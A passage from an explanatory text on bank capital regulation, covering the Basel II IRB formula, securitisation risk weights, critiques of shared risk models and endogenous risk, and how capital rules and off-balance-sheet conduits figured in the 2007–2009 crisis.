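X and Y are independent standard normal variables, so the change is also standard normal, and the company defaults if the change falls below N⁻¹(PD). A larger R makes each company's change depend more on X, so companies are more likely to default together. The formula then sets X at −3.09, a value so low that X falls below it in only one year in a thousand. In such a year the company defaults if Y is below (N⁻¹(PD) + 3.09 × √R) / √(1−R), and N converts that threshold into a probability. Multiplying the probability by LGD gives the loss in the bad year, and subtracting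 PD × LGD removes the expected loss.

The Basel Committee's *An Explanatory Note on the Basel II IRB Risk Weight Functions* (2005) describes X as reflecting the state of the global economy. Borrowers also depend on their industry and region, but the Committee put all such influences into one factor so that the capital required for a loan would depend only on that loan, whatever else the bank held. The economist Michael Gordy showed mathematically that essentially only models with a single common factor, applied to large portfolios of small loans, have this property. This property let banks and supervisors in many countries use the formula even if they could not have run a full portfolio model. But it also meant that a bank that lent only to property developers in one city did not have to hold more capital for being undiversified. The Committee calibrated the formula to well-diversified banks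 and left supervisors to deal with the others under the second pillar.

For companies, the Committee made R depend on PD. Its function is very nearly

R = 0.12 + 0.12 × e^(−50 × PD)

so R falls from 0.24 for the safest companies towards 0.12 for the riskiest. The reasoning, which supervisors' data from the Group of Ten countries supported, is that a weak company is more likely to fail through troubles of its own, whereas a strong one seldom fails unless the whole economy is doing badly. Small companies got a slightly lower R, and home mortgages a constant 0.15.

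The maturity adjustment raises the requirement for longer loans, whose borrowers have more time to deteriorate. With M as the maturity in years, it is

(1 + (M − 2.5) × b) / (1 − 1.5 × b), where b = (0.11852 − 0.05478 × ln PD)²

### What a lower estimate was worth

The table below uses a $100 million company loan with an LGD of 45% and a maturity of 2.5 years. The second column assumes a PD of 1%, and the third assumes the bank estimates 0.5% for the same borrower.

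| Step | PD 1% | PD 0.5% |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation R | 0.193 | 0.213 |
| Default probability in the once-in-a-thousand-years downturn | 14.0% | 9.8% |
| Loss in that year (× LGD) | 6.3% | 4.4% |
| Minus expected loss | 5.9% | 4.2% |
| Maturity adjustment | × 1.26 | × 1.33 |
| K | 7.4% | 5.6% |
| Risk weight (12.5 × K) | 92% | 70% |
| Capital for the loan | $7.4 million | $5.6 million |

The final figures agree with the tables in the Basel Committee's *Illustrative IRB Risk Weights* (2019), which leave out the scaling factor of 1.06. Halving the PD estimate lowers the capital the bank needs by $1.8 million. The capital that supports $100 million of such loans at the higher estimate therefore supports $133 million at the lower one, although the loans are no safer. The differences are much larger across the whole range, with risk weights rising from 14% at the minimum PD of 0.03% to 238%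 at a PD of 20%. A company loan with a PD of about 1.3% needs the same 8% capital as under Basel I.

Estimates of LGD had an even more direct effect, because K is proportional to LGD, so a bank that halves its LGD estimate halves its requirement. Every IRB bank estimated LGD itself for mortgages. A pool of mortgages with a PD of 1% has a weight of 56% if LGD is 45%, and 31% if LGD is 25%. The Committee worried that a few years of data might miss the long cycles in house prices, so for the first three years it did not let banks use a mortgage LGD below 10%. Even with that floor, the same pool could have a weight of about 13%, or $1 million of capital for $100 million of mortgages, compared with $4 million under Basel I and $2.8 million under the new standardised approach.

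A bank with only a few years of data could mistake a PD of 1% for one of 0.5%. The rules required at least five years of data, but supervisors could accept two years at the start, with the minimum rising by one year in each of the next three. Suppose a bank has 200 borrowers whose true PD is 1%. Over two years it should see four defaults on average. Even if defaults are independent, it has about a 24% chance of seeing two or fewer, which would suggest a PD of 0.5% or less. With five years of data, the chance of an estimate that low falls to about 7%.

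Assuming independence makes the data look more reliable than they are, though, because the formula itself links defaults through a common factor. When X is at its middle value of zero, companies with a true PD of 1% default at a rate of only 0.48%. The average is twice as high because it includes a few very bad years. By the same calculation, the default rate is below 1% in about 70% of years. A bank that averages only ordinary years will therefore enter roughly half the true PD and get the result in the third column of the table, however many borrowers it has. Other banks using the same years will make the same mistake. The Committee expected banks to estimate a proper average and also required stress tests, but a bank that started at the end of 2006 with two years of data could have relied on 2005 and 2006 alone.

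Banks also had an interest in low estimates, and later studies found that some of these estimates were too low. The Committee said it chose a confidence level as high as 99.9% partly because estimates could be wrong, and partly because tier 2 capital, which absorbs losses less well than tier 1, counted toward the requirement.

### Risk weights for securitisation tranches

Credit rating agencies supplied the estimate of risk when an IRB bank held part of a securitisation. Investors in a securitisation usually buy tranches, which are slices of the payments from a pool of loans. Senior tranches are paid first, and junior tranches take the first losses. If an agency had rated a tranche, the bank had to use the risk weight for that rating in its capital calculation, even if it thought the rating too generous.

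| Rating | Weight for the most senior tranche | Weight for other tranches | Capital for $100 million of the most senior tranche ($ million) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAA | 7% | 12% | 0.56 |
| AA | 8% | 15% | 0.64 |
| A | 12% | 20% | 0.96 |
| BBB | 60% | 75% | 4.8 |
| BBB− | 100% | 100% | 8 |
| BB+ | 250% | 250% | 20 |
| BB | 425% | 425% | 34 |
| BB− | 650% | 650% | 52 |
| Below BB− or unrated | Deduct from capital | Deduct from capital | 100 |

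These weights applied to pools of at least six loans of similar size. Pools with fewer loans had higher weights for the better ratings. The rules for the bottom of the scale closed some of the gaps that banks had exploited under Basel I. A bank that kept an unrated first-loss share now generally had to deduct it from its capital, whereas under Basel I it could sometimes treat it as an ordinary loan.

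The safest tranches had a risk weight of only 7%, so one dollar of capital could support about $179 of them. That weight was about half the 14% that the Committee's illustrative table gives for a loan to a large company with the minimum PD. A low weight is reasonable if the rating is right, because a senior tranche loses money only if a large part of the pool fails. But such losses come mainly when something hits most of the borrowers at once, and the requirement left very little room for a mistake about how likely that was. Capital requirements also rose steeply as ratings fell. If an agency downgraded a senior tranche from AAA to BB, a bank holding $100 million of it would need $34 million of capital instead of $0.56 million. Every other IRB bank with the same tranche would face the same increase on the same day.

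Basel II also changed the capital rules for the short-term credit lines that banks gave to vehicles issuing asset-backed commercial paper. Basel I had required no capital for an unused line of up to one year. Under the new standardised approach, a bank counted 20% of such a line, so a $100 million line backing pools of ordinary company loans needed $1.6 million of capital. However, supervisors could let banks hold no capital for lines that vehicles could draw on only in a general market disruption, when several vehicles could no longer sell new commercial paper although their assets were still sound. In such a disruption, many banks would have to lend at the same time, with no capital set aside for those lines.

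### Which errors banks would share

All IRB banks used the same formula, confidence level and correlation function, and they relied on the same agencies' ratings for securitisation tranches. An error in any of these would affect every bank. For example, a pool of mortgages with a PD of 1% and an LGD of 25% has a risk weight of 31% under the Committee's correlation (R) of 0.15. If the right correlation were 0.30, the weight would be 67%, and every bank that followed the rule would hold less than half the capital it needed. A bank could not discover this error by improving its own estimates of PD and LGD, because the Committee set the correlation.

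The common parts came partly from the banks themselves. To find R for mortgages and other retail loans, the Committee used supervisory data on past losses, but it also took the capital figures that large international banks had calculated for their own purposes and worked backwards to the correlation that would produce them. An error common to those banks' models could therefore have entered the rule for everyone. The Committee tried to keep the rule from replacing banks' own thinking. It said it did not prefer its chosen model over others, and it encouraged banks to manage risk with whatever models suited them best. But when the common formula required less capital than a bank's own model indicated, the Committee could not make the bank hold the higher amount.

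Each bank, however, made its own estimates of PD and LGD, so two banks could give different figures for the same borrower. This is unfair to the bank with the higher estimate, but it gives the system some protection because other banks need not make the same error. How much protection depends on why the estimates differ. Random errors would partly cancel out across banks, but errors from using data from the same few prosperous years would not, nor would a general tendency to choose the lower of two defensible figures.

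Even with perfect estimates, the requirement would have allowed many banks to fail together. The formula gives each bank a 0.1% chance per year of losing more than its capital. If all banks are as diversified as the Committee assumed, hold exactly the minimum, and depend on the same global factor, X, they all run out of capital together when X falls below −3.09. This is the same outcome as in the example of the five identical banks, but with a smaller probability. Actual banks lend in different places and usually hold more than the minimum, so their failures would be less closely linked. But the formula required the same capital for a loan whether one bank made such loans or all of them did.

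## The early warnings: how shared risk models can make banks fail together

In 2000 and 2001, while the Basel Committee was drafting Basel II, several economists warned that putting banks' risk models into the rules might make the banking system less safe. A bank uses its risk model to decide how many risky assets it can hold. If many banks have similar models, they may all decide to sell on the same day, and their sales then cause losses that none of the models predicted.

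Danielsson (2000), in *The Emperor has no Clothes*, tested several common models on market data and argued against basing regulation on them. Persaud wrote *Sending the herd off the cliff edge* (2000) while he was head of trading and research at the American bank State Street. It won a prize from the Institute of International Finance, an association of banks, and the BIS printed it in the proceedings of a workshop in 2001. In May of that year, Daníelsson, Embrechts and colleagues (2001) told the Committee in *An Academic Response to Basel II* that its proposals could bring on the crises they were meant to prevent. Charles Goodhart, the historian of the Committee's early years, was one of its seven authors.

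The critics thought banks might share a reaction to losses, a model, the data behind it, and an incentive. A remedy for one may do nothing for another. For instance, using different models helps little if they are all based on data from the same calm years.

### Endogenous risk

Unlike a weather forecast, a forecast of financial risk can change what it predicts, because banks trade on it. Economists use the term endogenous risk for risk that market participants create by reacting to one another, as opposed to shocks from outside. The models of the time estimated volatility from past prices as if banks' own trades did not affect prices. This did little harm in calm markets, where buyers and sellers with different plans roughly cancelled one another out, but in a crisis many of them want to make the same trade. Danielsson concluded that "a risk model breaks down when used for its intended purpose",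 a version of Goodhart's law, which holds that statistical relationships break down when governments base policy on them.

The response to the Committee gives two examples. By the summer of 1998, many banks, hedge funds and companies had borrowed yen at low interest rates to buy dollar assets, and most expected the dollar to keep rising. After Russia defaulted in August, the dollar weakened and they all tried to get out of the same trade. In October the dollar fell from 131 yen to 112 in two days. The other example is the stock market crash of 1987. Many institutions were using portfolio insurance, a strategy that limits losses by trading futures contracts as prices move. It worked well until they all tried to make identical trades and the futures markets stopped functioning properly.

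Both episodes are good evidence of endogenous risk but weak evidence against Basel. Danielsson accepts that regulation played no direct role in 1987, and many yen borrowers were not banks. He thinks the Russian crisis is stronger evidence against regulation, because by 1998 most financial institutions used similar models, often with similar limits that regulation had encouraged. Even so, he writes that nobody yet knew whether regulation made such crises worse, and he puts the burden of proof on the regulators.

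### The same reaction: a selling loop

According to Persaud, a bank typically controlled its trading by setting a limit on its one-day VaR and selling when VaR rose above the limit.

Suppose ten banks each hold $100 million of the same asset, and its daily volatility (the standard deviation of its daily returns) is 1%. If returns are normally distributed, each bank's 99% VaR is 2.33 standard deviations, or $2.33 million. Suppose this is also each bank's VaR limit. If bad news doubles volatility to 2%, the limit allows each bank only $50 million of the asset, so all ten must sell half their holdings at once. The effect on the market depends on who is willing to buy. The table assumes that every $100 million the banks sell adds 0.1 percentage points to daily volatility.

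| Stage | Daily volatility | Most that each bank may hold ($ million) | Amount each bank must sell ($ million) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the news | 1.00% | 100 | 0 |
| After the news | 2.00% | 50 | 50 |
| After the first sales | 2.50% | 40 | 10 |
| After the second sales | 2.60% | 38.5 | 1.5 |
| Where the loop ends | 2.62% | 38.2 | 0 |

The news alone would have made the banks sell half their holdings, and the loop makes them sell 62%. The example leaves out the fall in price, which would reduce the banks' capital and might lead them to lower their limits as well. The total rise in volatility is about the same as in 1998, when the volatility of some assets went from 16 to 40, according to Danielsson. Under a fixed VaR limit, a rise of that size would force a bank to sell 60% of its position.

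The loop can also spread to assets unrelated to the bad news. Persaud imagines a group of banks that own both Korean property and British technology shares. Bad news about the shares pushes these banks over their limits, so they sell both. Prices in the two markets fall together, so the measured correlation between them rises. That raises VaR at other banks, which hold less of these assets but now sell too.

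He also points out that a VaR limit protects a bank well if only one or two banks have one, but causes trouble when all of them do. The same example shows how much the number of sellers matters.

| Banks that follow the limit | Final daily volatility | What each of them can still hold ($ million) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 of 10 | 2.05% | 48.8 |
| 5 of 10 | 2.28% | 43.8 |
| 10 of 10 | 2.62% | 38.2 |

If the five banks without a binding limit also bought half of what the others sold, volatility would settle at about 2.13%.

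Banks can also get this benefit while still using VaR, if they estimate volatility over different periods. Suppose volatility jumps from 1% to 2% and stays there for ten days. A bank that uses the last 25 days estimates it at 1.48% and is allowed to hold $67 million. A bank that uses the last 250 days estimates it at 1.06% and is allowed to hold $94 million, so it has little to sell. If volatility stays high, the second bank will have to sell more, but over months. *Impact of value-at-risk models on market stability* simulates traders who must cut their positions when VaR passes a threshold, and finds that selling cycles are more likely when the traders estimate volatility over a short period.

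The choice of model can matter as much. In the last quarter of 1997, the Hang Seng, Hong Kong's main share index, fell by more than 15% in one day. Danielsson compared two models over that quarter. One, GARCH, gives heavy weight to recent price movements. Its VaR reached 19% of the shares' value and took more than a month to settle. Much of this came from an 18% rise after the crash, because GARCH treats rises and falls alike. The other model, based on extreme value theory, uses the largest losses in a long history, and its VaR stayed fairly stable. Two banks using these models would have traded very differently, though both models underestimated the losses that quarter.

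The Basel capital charge reacted slowly because it normally followed the 60-day average of VaR. If VaR doubled overnight, the charge rose by less than 2% on the first day and took 60 days to double. The rapid selling in the loop therefore comes mainly from limits that banks set for themselves. Persaud complained that the Basel Committee supported the fashion for such limits, which is a weaker criticism than saying that its rule forced the sales.

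As evidence, he counted 78 currency crashes in 72 countries after September 1992, defining a crash as a 10% fall in the real exchange rate within three months. About 70% of them happened in only three years. The latest wave had spread from Thailand and Indonesia to Korea, Russia and Brazil, countries that traded little with one another but had investors in common. This pattern fits with investors selling together, but it does not show whether they sold because of VaR limits or for other reasons, such as fear of being the last to sell.

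### What formal models of the loop found

To isolate the effect of VaR limits, economists modelled a whole market with and without them. In *The impact of risk regulation on price dynamics*, Danielsson, Shin and Zigrand (2004) found that the limits lowered average prices, reduced liquidity and raised volatility, and that these effects were strongest in crises.

The response to the Basel Committee draws on an earlier version of this work to explain the mechanism. Without regulation, when prices fall and cautious traders want to sell, traders more willing to take risks buy. A VaR limit stops these bolder traders from buying, so the price has to fall further to attract someone else. In some simulations, nobody could buy enough and the market broke down, although it would have survived without the rule. *Asset Price Dynamics with Value-at-Risk Constrained Traders* similarly finds deeper and longer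 price troughs when VaR limits are widespread.

Danielsson, Shin and Zigrand (2013), in *Endogenous and Systemic Risk*, solved a model in which the banks do not mind risk at all. They maximise expected profit, and the only thing that restrains them is a rule that their VaR may not exceed their capital. Other investors buy more when the price is low. The resulting volatility is

volatility = s × w × e^(−w) × Ei(w)

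Here s is the volatility that outside shocks would cause if there were no banks, and Ei is the exponential integral, a standard function. The variable w measures the size of the other investors relative to the banks' capital, so it rises as the banks lose money. Danielsson and colleagues set s at 40% a year. The formula then gives a volatility of about 28% when w is 1, 59% when w is 3, and 45% when w is 10.

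Well-capitalised banks make the market calmer than it would be without them, because they have room to buy when others sell. After losses, the limit forces them to sell as prices fall, which makes the market much more volatile. Once they have almost no capital left, they are too small to have much effect, and volatility returns towards 40%. In a version of the model with two securities whose fundamentals are unrelated, the prices become correlated because the same banks sell both.

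The calm phase is also dangerous. Low volatility reduces VaR, so banks can buy more with the same capital, and their buying keeps volatility low. A supervisor looking at their models would see risk falling while the banks built up positions they might later have to sell.

Other models give mixed results. In *What happens when you regulate risk*, VaR rules make one form of systemic crisis less likely, but they also make markets more volatile, less liquid and prone to larger falls. In *Equilibrium impact of value-at-risk regulation*, Leippold, Trojani and Vanini (2006) let banks anticipate that the limit might bind later, and found that the rule could raise or lower share price volatility. They also found that it can lead banks to take more risk when volatility is high, which is the opposite of the selling loop. The loop is therefore only a possible result of VaR rules, and its size depends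 on how far ahead banks plan and how much capital other buyers have.

### The same model

Banks can also fail together without selling anything to one another. If their models all underestimate the losses from the same event, they all hold too little capital for it.

One such error came from the Committee's √10 rule for turning a one-day VaR into a ten-day one. The rule is correct only if returns are normally distributed and independent, with constant volatility, and Danielsson says none of these conditions holds. For a one-day VaR of $1 million, the rule gives a ten-day figure of $3.2 million, but he considers $1.5 million or $6 million just as plausible. Risk managers told him they knew about the problem but used the rule anyway because supervisors required a ten-day number. If $6 million were right, every bank that followed the rule would report about half its true VaR, although the Committee's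 multiplier of three was meant to cover such errors.

The effects of a shared model are simpler to study in insurance, because insurers can all misjudge a hurricane without setting off a run of sales. In *A simulation of the insurance industry*, Heinrich, Sabuco and Farmer (2021) simulated insurers that cover catastrophes in four regions. Each region has a catastrophe about every 33 years on average. Each of the four risk models underestimates the risk in one region and overestimates it in the other three, so all four are equally accurate overall. The researchers compared an industry in which every insurer uses the same model with industries that use two, three or four models. They ran each version 400 times, with the same catastrophes in every version.

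| Occasions on which more than 10% of firms failed at once | All firms use one model | Firms use four models |
|---|---|---|
| With reinsurance | 4,212 | 1,561 |
| Without reinsurance | 4,385 | 1,229 |

Occasions when at least one firm failed were about as common in every version, but large joint failures were much rarer with four risk models than with one. If all insurers share a model, a catastrophe in a region it underestimates leaves every insurer short of capital, whereas with four models only about a quarter are short. Using four models raised average premiums by less than 1% and cut the number of risks that nobody would insure by about half.

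Heinrich and colleagues fear that Solvency II, the European Union's capital rules for insurers, has made the industry's risk models less diverse. Insurers may use only certified models, and many find it easier to buy one from an outside vendor. In a survey of insurers and reinsurers in Bermuda, the share that relied on a single vendor's model rose from 39% in 2011 to 59% in 2017. The rise is consistent with their concern, but nearly half of it came before Solvency II took effect in 2016, and the survey does not cover insurers in the EU.

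The simulation also assumes that different models make different errors, which real supervisors cannot rely on. When Danielsson tested four types of model on shares, bonds, currencies and commodities, all four overestimated the risk of bonds and underestimated the risk of Microsoft shares. Requiring banks to choose different models from these four would not have protected them against either error. And if one model is better than the rest, diversity means that some banks must use a worse one.

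Risk managers also had a practical objection. VoxEU quotes a comment by Jan-Peter Onstwedder on a 2011 article by Danielsson. Onstwedder agreed that every model based on the past has shortcomings, but he still needed "something practical, objective, and understandable" to measure risk and set limits, and he asked the critics to offer an alternative. In 2000, Danielsson had suggested that regulators replace model-based capital requirements with ones that change with the state of the economy, or with arrangements in which banks insure one another.

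### The same data

Most risk models of the 1990s were fitted to the same few years of prices. Danielsson notes that volatility had been low for about half a decade before the Russian crisis, apart from some turbulence in 1997 that was mostly confined to Asia. A bank could therefore conclude that markets were safe whichever method it chose.

This problem is worst for correlations. Danielsson reports monthly figures for pairs of national markets from a 1994 study by Erb, Harvey and Viskanta. The correlation between the United States and Germany was 8.6% in months when both markets rose and 52% in months when both fell. For the United States and Britain, the figures were 32% and 58%. A model estimated mainly from good months will therefore overstate how much protection banks get from holding assets in different countries. Every bank that diversifies on this basis will have too little capital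 in the same bad month.

Longer data histories make VaR somewhat more reliable. Danielsson estimated VaR for oil prices using a GARCH model that allows for more extreme returns than the normal distribution. With 300 days of data, losses exceeded VaR on 38% more days than they should have, and with 2,000 days of data, on only 4% more. Longer histories also made VaR fluctuate less from day to day. But many banks preferred short histories, and the Committee's one-year minimum allowed this. Even if all banks used the same longer history, they would still share its gaps, because it could not include a type of crisis that had not yet happened.

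Daníelsson and colleagues extended the argument to Basel II's third pillar, which required banks to publish more about their risks. Public information can prevent a crisis based on a misunderstanding, but it also gives all banks the same picture of the market, so they act more alike if a crisis does come. They did not object to banks reporting their positions to supervisors, but they worried about supervisors publishing the totals. Persaud made a similar point about governments that publish their foreign currency reserves every day. Investors who see reserves falling learn that others are leaving, and leave too. He favoured monthly or quarterly publication.

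### The same incentive

Banks with separate models and data can still choose the same assets because it is in their interest. The standard advice to diversify can lead them to do this. Suppose two banks each have $100 million in loans and $8 million in capital, and they can lend in two independent markets. In a given year, loans in each market have a 4% chance of losing 10% of their value and a 1% chance of losing 50%.

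| | Each bank lends in its own market | Each bank lends half in each market |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that a given bank fails | 5% | 2.15% |
| Chance that at least one bank fails | 9.75% | 2.15% |
| Chance that both fail | 0.25% | 2.15% |

Diversifying cuts each bank's own risk of failure by more than half. But the banks now have identical portfolios and can only fail together, so a joint failure becomes nearly nine times as likely. In this example, the public is worse off if the failure of both banks costs more than five times as much as the failure of one.

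The economist Wolf Wagner analysed this conflict formally and concluded that full diversification can be undesirable for the system even though it makes each bank safer. The result depends on very large losses being possible. If the worst outcome in either market were a 10% loss, with a 5% probability, diversifying would reduce each bank's risk of failure to 0.25% and leave the risk of joint failure unchanged. In *Towards a Proper Assignment of Systemic Risk* (2013), Loepfe, Cabrales and Sánchez studied shocks that spread through financial networks and found that diversification becomes harmful once about 2% of shocks come from a distribution with extreme losses. A capital rule that measures each bank's risk separately will reward diversification, if it accounts for it at all, and will miss the higher risk of joint failure.

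VaR rules also gave banks a reason to shift losses past the 99% threshold, where VaR doesn't measure them. Danielsson describes a pair of options trades that does this by reducing the losses VaR measures and increasing the rarer ones beyond the threshold. A bank that makes these trades reports less risk while taking on more, and every bank under the same threshold has the same reason to make them.

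But banks have many reasons to herd even without a capital rule, and Persaud lists three. Copying others is an easy way to use their information. Employers often judge bankers and investors against their competitors, so differing from them is risky. And people are more likely to lose their jobs for being wrong alone than for being wrong with everyone else. American banks had crowded into Latin American loans in the 1970s for reasons unrelated to Basel.

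The economists Viral Acharya and Tanju Yorulmazer add the prospect of a rescue. When one bank fails, the government can let its shareholders lose everything, because healthy banks can buy the assets. When most banks fail together, it will probably step in. Suppose each of two banks has a 5% chance of failing. If they make different loans and fail independently, the chance of a joint failure, and so of a rescue, is 0.25%. If they make the same loans, it is 5%. But a bank that makes different loans has a 4.75% chance of surviving while its rival fails, and can then buy the rival cheaply. With these numbers, a bank's owners gain from copying whenever a rescue is worth more to them than that purchase. This incentive comes from rescue policy rather than the Basel formula, so replacing the formula with many national ones would not remove it.

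### How much supervisors could have done

Basel II combined formulas with supervisors' judgment. A supervisor who saw many banks crowding into one market could have used the second pillar to demand extra capital from them. Banks also modelled their own risks, so, as Danielsson concedes, they would not all follow the same strategy.

But a supervisor who examines a single bank cannot see whether many banks are taking the same positions. Persaud observed that national regulators warned one another when a bank's positions threatened the bank itself, but not when the combined positions of banks worldwide threatened a foreign market. He wanted regulators to share what they knew and act almost as one global regulator. If they saw banks herding into a market, they would require extra capital for "strategic risk" without saying which market they had in mind, since naming it could trigger a sell-off.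 Alternatively, banks could pay in good times for the right to borrow from the central bank in a crisis.

The critics did not agree on how much discretion supervisors should have. Daníelsson and colleagues feared that the second pillar would lead to uneven treatment of banks in different countries unless someone monitored it internationally, and they thought such monitoring unlikely. Yet uneven treatment might also have made banks less alike, and elsewhere in the response their main concern was that banks would become too similar. Persaud's proposal would be hard to carry out, because supervisors would have to recognise a dangerous crowd while prices were still rising and the models showed little risk.

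Persaud also wanted some investors to stay outside the rules, so that someone could buy when every bank had to sell. He thought hedge funds suited this role, as long as only people who could afford the losses invested in them. But by 2000 he saw banks' credit and disclosure policies weakening the large hedge funds, and market liquidity falling as the funds shrank. An investor with no VaR limits who borrows from banks that have them may lose that credit just when others need a buyer.

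## The crisis of 2007–2009 and how far the accords caused it

When the financial crisis began in August 2007, the large banks of the United States and Europe were working under different capital rules.

| Banks | Capital rules in August 2007 | In force since |
|---|---|---|
| US commercial banks | Basel I, with risk weights for securitisation tranches that depended on credit ratings | 2002, for the rating-based weights |
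| The largest US investment banks | A regime modelled on Basel II, in which banks used their internal models | 2004 |
| European banks | Basel II at some banks, Basel I at others | 2007–2008, for Basel II |

This timing is the main objection to blaming Basel II. Acharya, Schnabl and Suarez (2013), in *Securitization without risk transfer*, note that US commercial banks and some European banks were still under Basel I that August. The banks that had switched to Basel II had done so only months earlier, after years of heavy buying. Erel, Nadauld and Stulz (2012), in *Why Did Holdings of Highly Rated Securitization Tranches Differ So Much*, estimate that US bank holding companies' investments in tranches rated AAA, AA or A rose from $64 billion in 2002 to $228 billion at the end of 2006.

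Basel II may have affected some purchases before it took effect. The Basel Committee published the final text in June 2004, so a European bank that bought a five-year security in 2005 could calculate how little capital the security would soon require. But US commercial banks had no such date to wait for in 2007. The rule that mattered most for their tranches was a national one that US regulators adopted in November 2001. It based risk weights on credit ratings, as the Committee was then planning to do in Basel II. A critic can fairly treat both rules as the same idea, but no international agreement required the United States to adopt it early.

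### What the rules charged for a mortgage

Before the 2001 rule, the US risk weight for a mortgage security depended on who had issued or guaranteed it. Securities from Fannie Mae, a government-sponsored mortgage company, had a weight of 20%, and private securities of similar risk had 50% or more. Under the new rule, any tranche rated AAA or AA had a weight of 20%, an A tranche 50% and a BBB tranche 100%. A bank needed a dollar of capital for every dollar it held in the first-loss tranche.

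| $100 million of | Rule | Risk weight | Capital ($ million) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAA company bonds | Basel I | 100% | 8 |
| Home mortgages | Basel I | 50% | 4 |
| Home mortgages | Basel II, standardised approach | 35% | 2.8 |
| AAA tranches | US rule of 2001 | 20% | 1.6 |
| The most senior AAA tranches | Basel II, IRB approach | 7% | 0.56 |

A US bank therefore needed 60% less capital for AAA tranches than for the same amount of mortgages, and 80% less than for AAA company bonds. The tranches also paid more interest than other securities with the same rating. Suppose a company bond earns 0.2 percentage points more than the bank pays for its funding, and a tranche earns 0.4 points more. On $100 million, the bond returns $0.2 million on $8 million of capital, or 2.5% a year. The tranche returns $0.4 million on $1.6 million, or 25%.

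A lower requirement for the tranche was not wrong in itself, because other investors took the first losses. More than 80% of the value of subprime mortgage deals received an AAA rating, according to a study that Erel and colleagues cite. Suppose that banks turn $100 million of mortgages into $80 million of AAA tranches, which they keep, and $20 million of junior tranches, which hedge funds buy. The banks' required capital falls from $4 million to $1.28 million. If the mortgages lose 2% of their value, the hedge funds bear the whole loss. At a 27% loss, the hedge funds lose their full $20 million and the banks lose $7 million, more than five times their required capital. *Blame the Models* (Daníelsson, 2008) describes a security whose estimated loss rose from 2% to 27%.

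A downgrade raised the capital requirement at every bank that held the tranche, as it did under Basel II. Under the US rule, a fall from AAA to BBB multiplied the requirement by five. A bank that could not raise the extra capital had to sell assets or lend less.

### How banks kept assets off their balance sheets

Banks could lower the requirement much further by holding assets through a conduit, a separate company that a bank sets up to buy loans and securities. Most of a conduit's assets matured in three to five years. It paid for them by selling asset-backed commercial paper, which usually matured in 30 days or less, to money market funds and other cautious investors. When the paper came due, the conduit sold new paper to repay the old.

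Investors bought the paper because the sponsoring bank promised to repay them if the conduit could not. If the bank gave a credit guarantee, it had to pay whatever happened to the conduit's assets, and it needed as much capital as if it owned them. If it gave a liquidity guarantee, it had to pay only if the assets were not in default. US and most European regulators treated a liquidity guarantee as protection against a temporary shortage of cash and required no capital for it.

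In practice, liquidity guarantees covered credit losses too. Banks wrote the contracts so that assets counted as in default only after a slow-moving measure, such as the share of borrowers behind on payments, passed a set level. The median maturity of the outstanding paper was 28 days, so investors who saw trouble coming could stop renewing and take their money out before the assets counted as in default. This left the bank with the assets.

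US regulators had a chance to stop this. The energy company Enron had hidden debt in similar vehicles before it failed in 2001, and the US accounting standards board then moved to make banks put conduits on their balance sheets. Growth in asset-backed commercial paper stalled until late 2004. In July 2004, bank regulators decided that conduit assets would stay out of risk-weighted assets even if accounting rules put them on the balance sheet. They required capital on only 10% of the amount under a liquidity guarantee, or $0.16 million for $100 million of AAA tranches. Paper that commercial banks backed with liquidity guarantees grew from $500 billion in September 2004 to $900 billion in July 2007.

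US banks also had to meet a leverage ratio, which should have counted these assets. But a bank could leave a conduit out of that ratio too if it sold the conduit's expected loss to an outside investor. Default rates had been so low that the expected loss was about 0.1% of the assets. A bank could therefore remove $100 million of assets from its leverage ratio by selling about $100,000 of notes, while keeping almost all of the risk.

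Acharya and colleagues collected data on every conduit that the rating agency Moody's covered. In January 2007 there were 301, with $1.24 trillion of paper outstanding, and commercial banks sponsored about three quarters of it.

| Sponsor | Conduit paper ($ billion) | Relative to the bank's tier 1 capital | Reported tier 1 ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| ABN Amro (Netherlands) | 68.6 | 220% | 8.5% |
| Société Générale (France) | 38.6 | 131% | 7.8% |
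| Deutsche Bank (Germany) | 38.7 | 125% | 8.5% |
| Citigroup (United States) | 92.7 | 102% | 8.6% |
| Bank of America (United States) | 45.7 | 50% | 8.6% |

Reported capital ratios did not show investors how exposed a bank was to its conduits. Relative to its capital, ABN Amro had more than four times as much conduit paper as Bank of America, but the two banks reported almost the same ratio.

Acharya and colleagues tested whether capital rules led banks to use conduits, using data on 126 large American and European banks from 2000 to 2006. Banks with less equity relative to total assets had more paper under liquidity guarantees. When that ratio was 2.6 percentage points higher (one standard deviation), the amount of such paper was lower by about 10% of the bank's equity, compared with an average amount of 25% of equity. The researchers found no such link for credit guarantees, which gave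 investors nearly the same protection but saved the bank no capital. If banks had wanted conduits simply as investments, both types of guarantee should have followed the same pattern.

Their estimate of the profits supports the same conclusion. The few banks that reported their fees earned about 0.1% a year on conduit assets. Without the exemption, a bank would have needed 8% capital for assets with a 100% risk weight. If shareholders wanted 5 percentage points more than the riskless rate, that capital would have cost the bank 0.4% of the assets a year, and the conduit would have lost money. For AAA tranches under the US rule of 2001, the same calculation gives a cost of only 0.08%, so a conduit full of them could have made a very small profit even without the exemption.

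The best comparison is with Spain and Portugal, where regulators required the same capital for assets in a conduit as for assets on the balance sheet, and banks sponsored no conduits. Two countries are a small sample, and their banks may have differed in other ways. Still, both countries had adopted the same accord as their neighbours, so Basel I did not prevent a country from requiring equal capital for both kinds of asset.

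Basel II was stricter on conduits than the rule it replaced in most of Europe, because its standardised approach counted 20% of a liquidity guarantee and the old rule counted none of it. A bank that guaranteed $100 million of AAA tranches had to hold $0.32 million of capital under the new rule. If Europe had adopted Basel II five years earlier, its banks would have had slightly less reason to build conduits but more reason to hold senior tranches directly.

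### Who bore the losses

On 9 August 2007 the French bank BNP Paribas stopped withdrawals from three funds because it could no longer value their American mortgage securities. Within a day, the gap between the interest rate on overnight asset-backed commercial paper and the Federal Reserve's policy rate rose from 0.1 to 1.5 percentage points. Outstanding paper fell from $1.3 trillion in July to $833 billion in December. Investors withdrew fastest from conduits whose sponsors gave the weakest guarantees. The paper of conduits that could postpone repayment for up to 60 days shrank by about half relative to that of conduits with liquidity guarantees.

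Acharya and colleagues then checked what happened to investors who held paper in July 2007 and simply waited for repayment.

| Guarantee | Paper in July 2007 ($ billion) | Share in default by December 2008 |
|---|---|---|
| Liquidity | 844 | 0% |
| Credit | 204 | 0% |
| Extendible notes (repayment can be postponed) | 243 | 7.4% |
| Structured investment vehicle (part of its debt has no guarantee) | 104 | 16.6% |
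| All | 1,396 | 2.5% |

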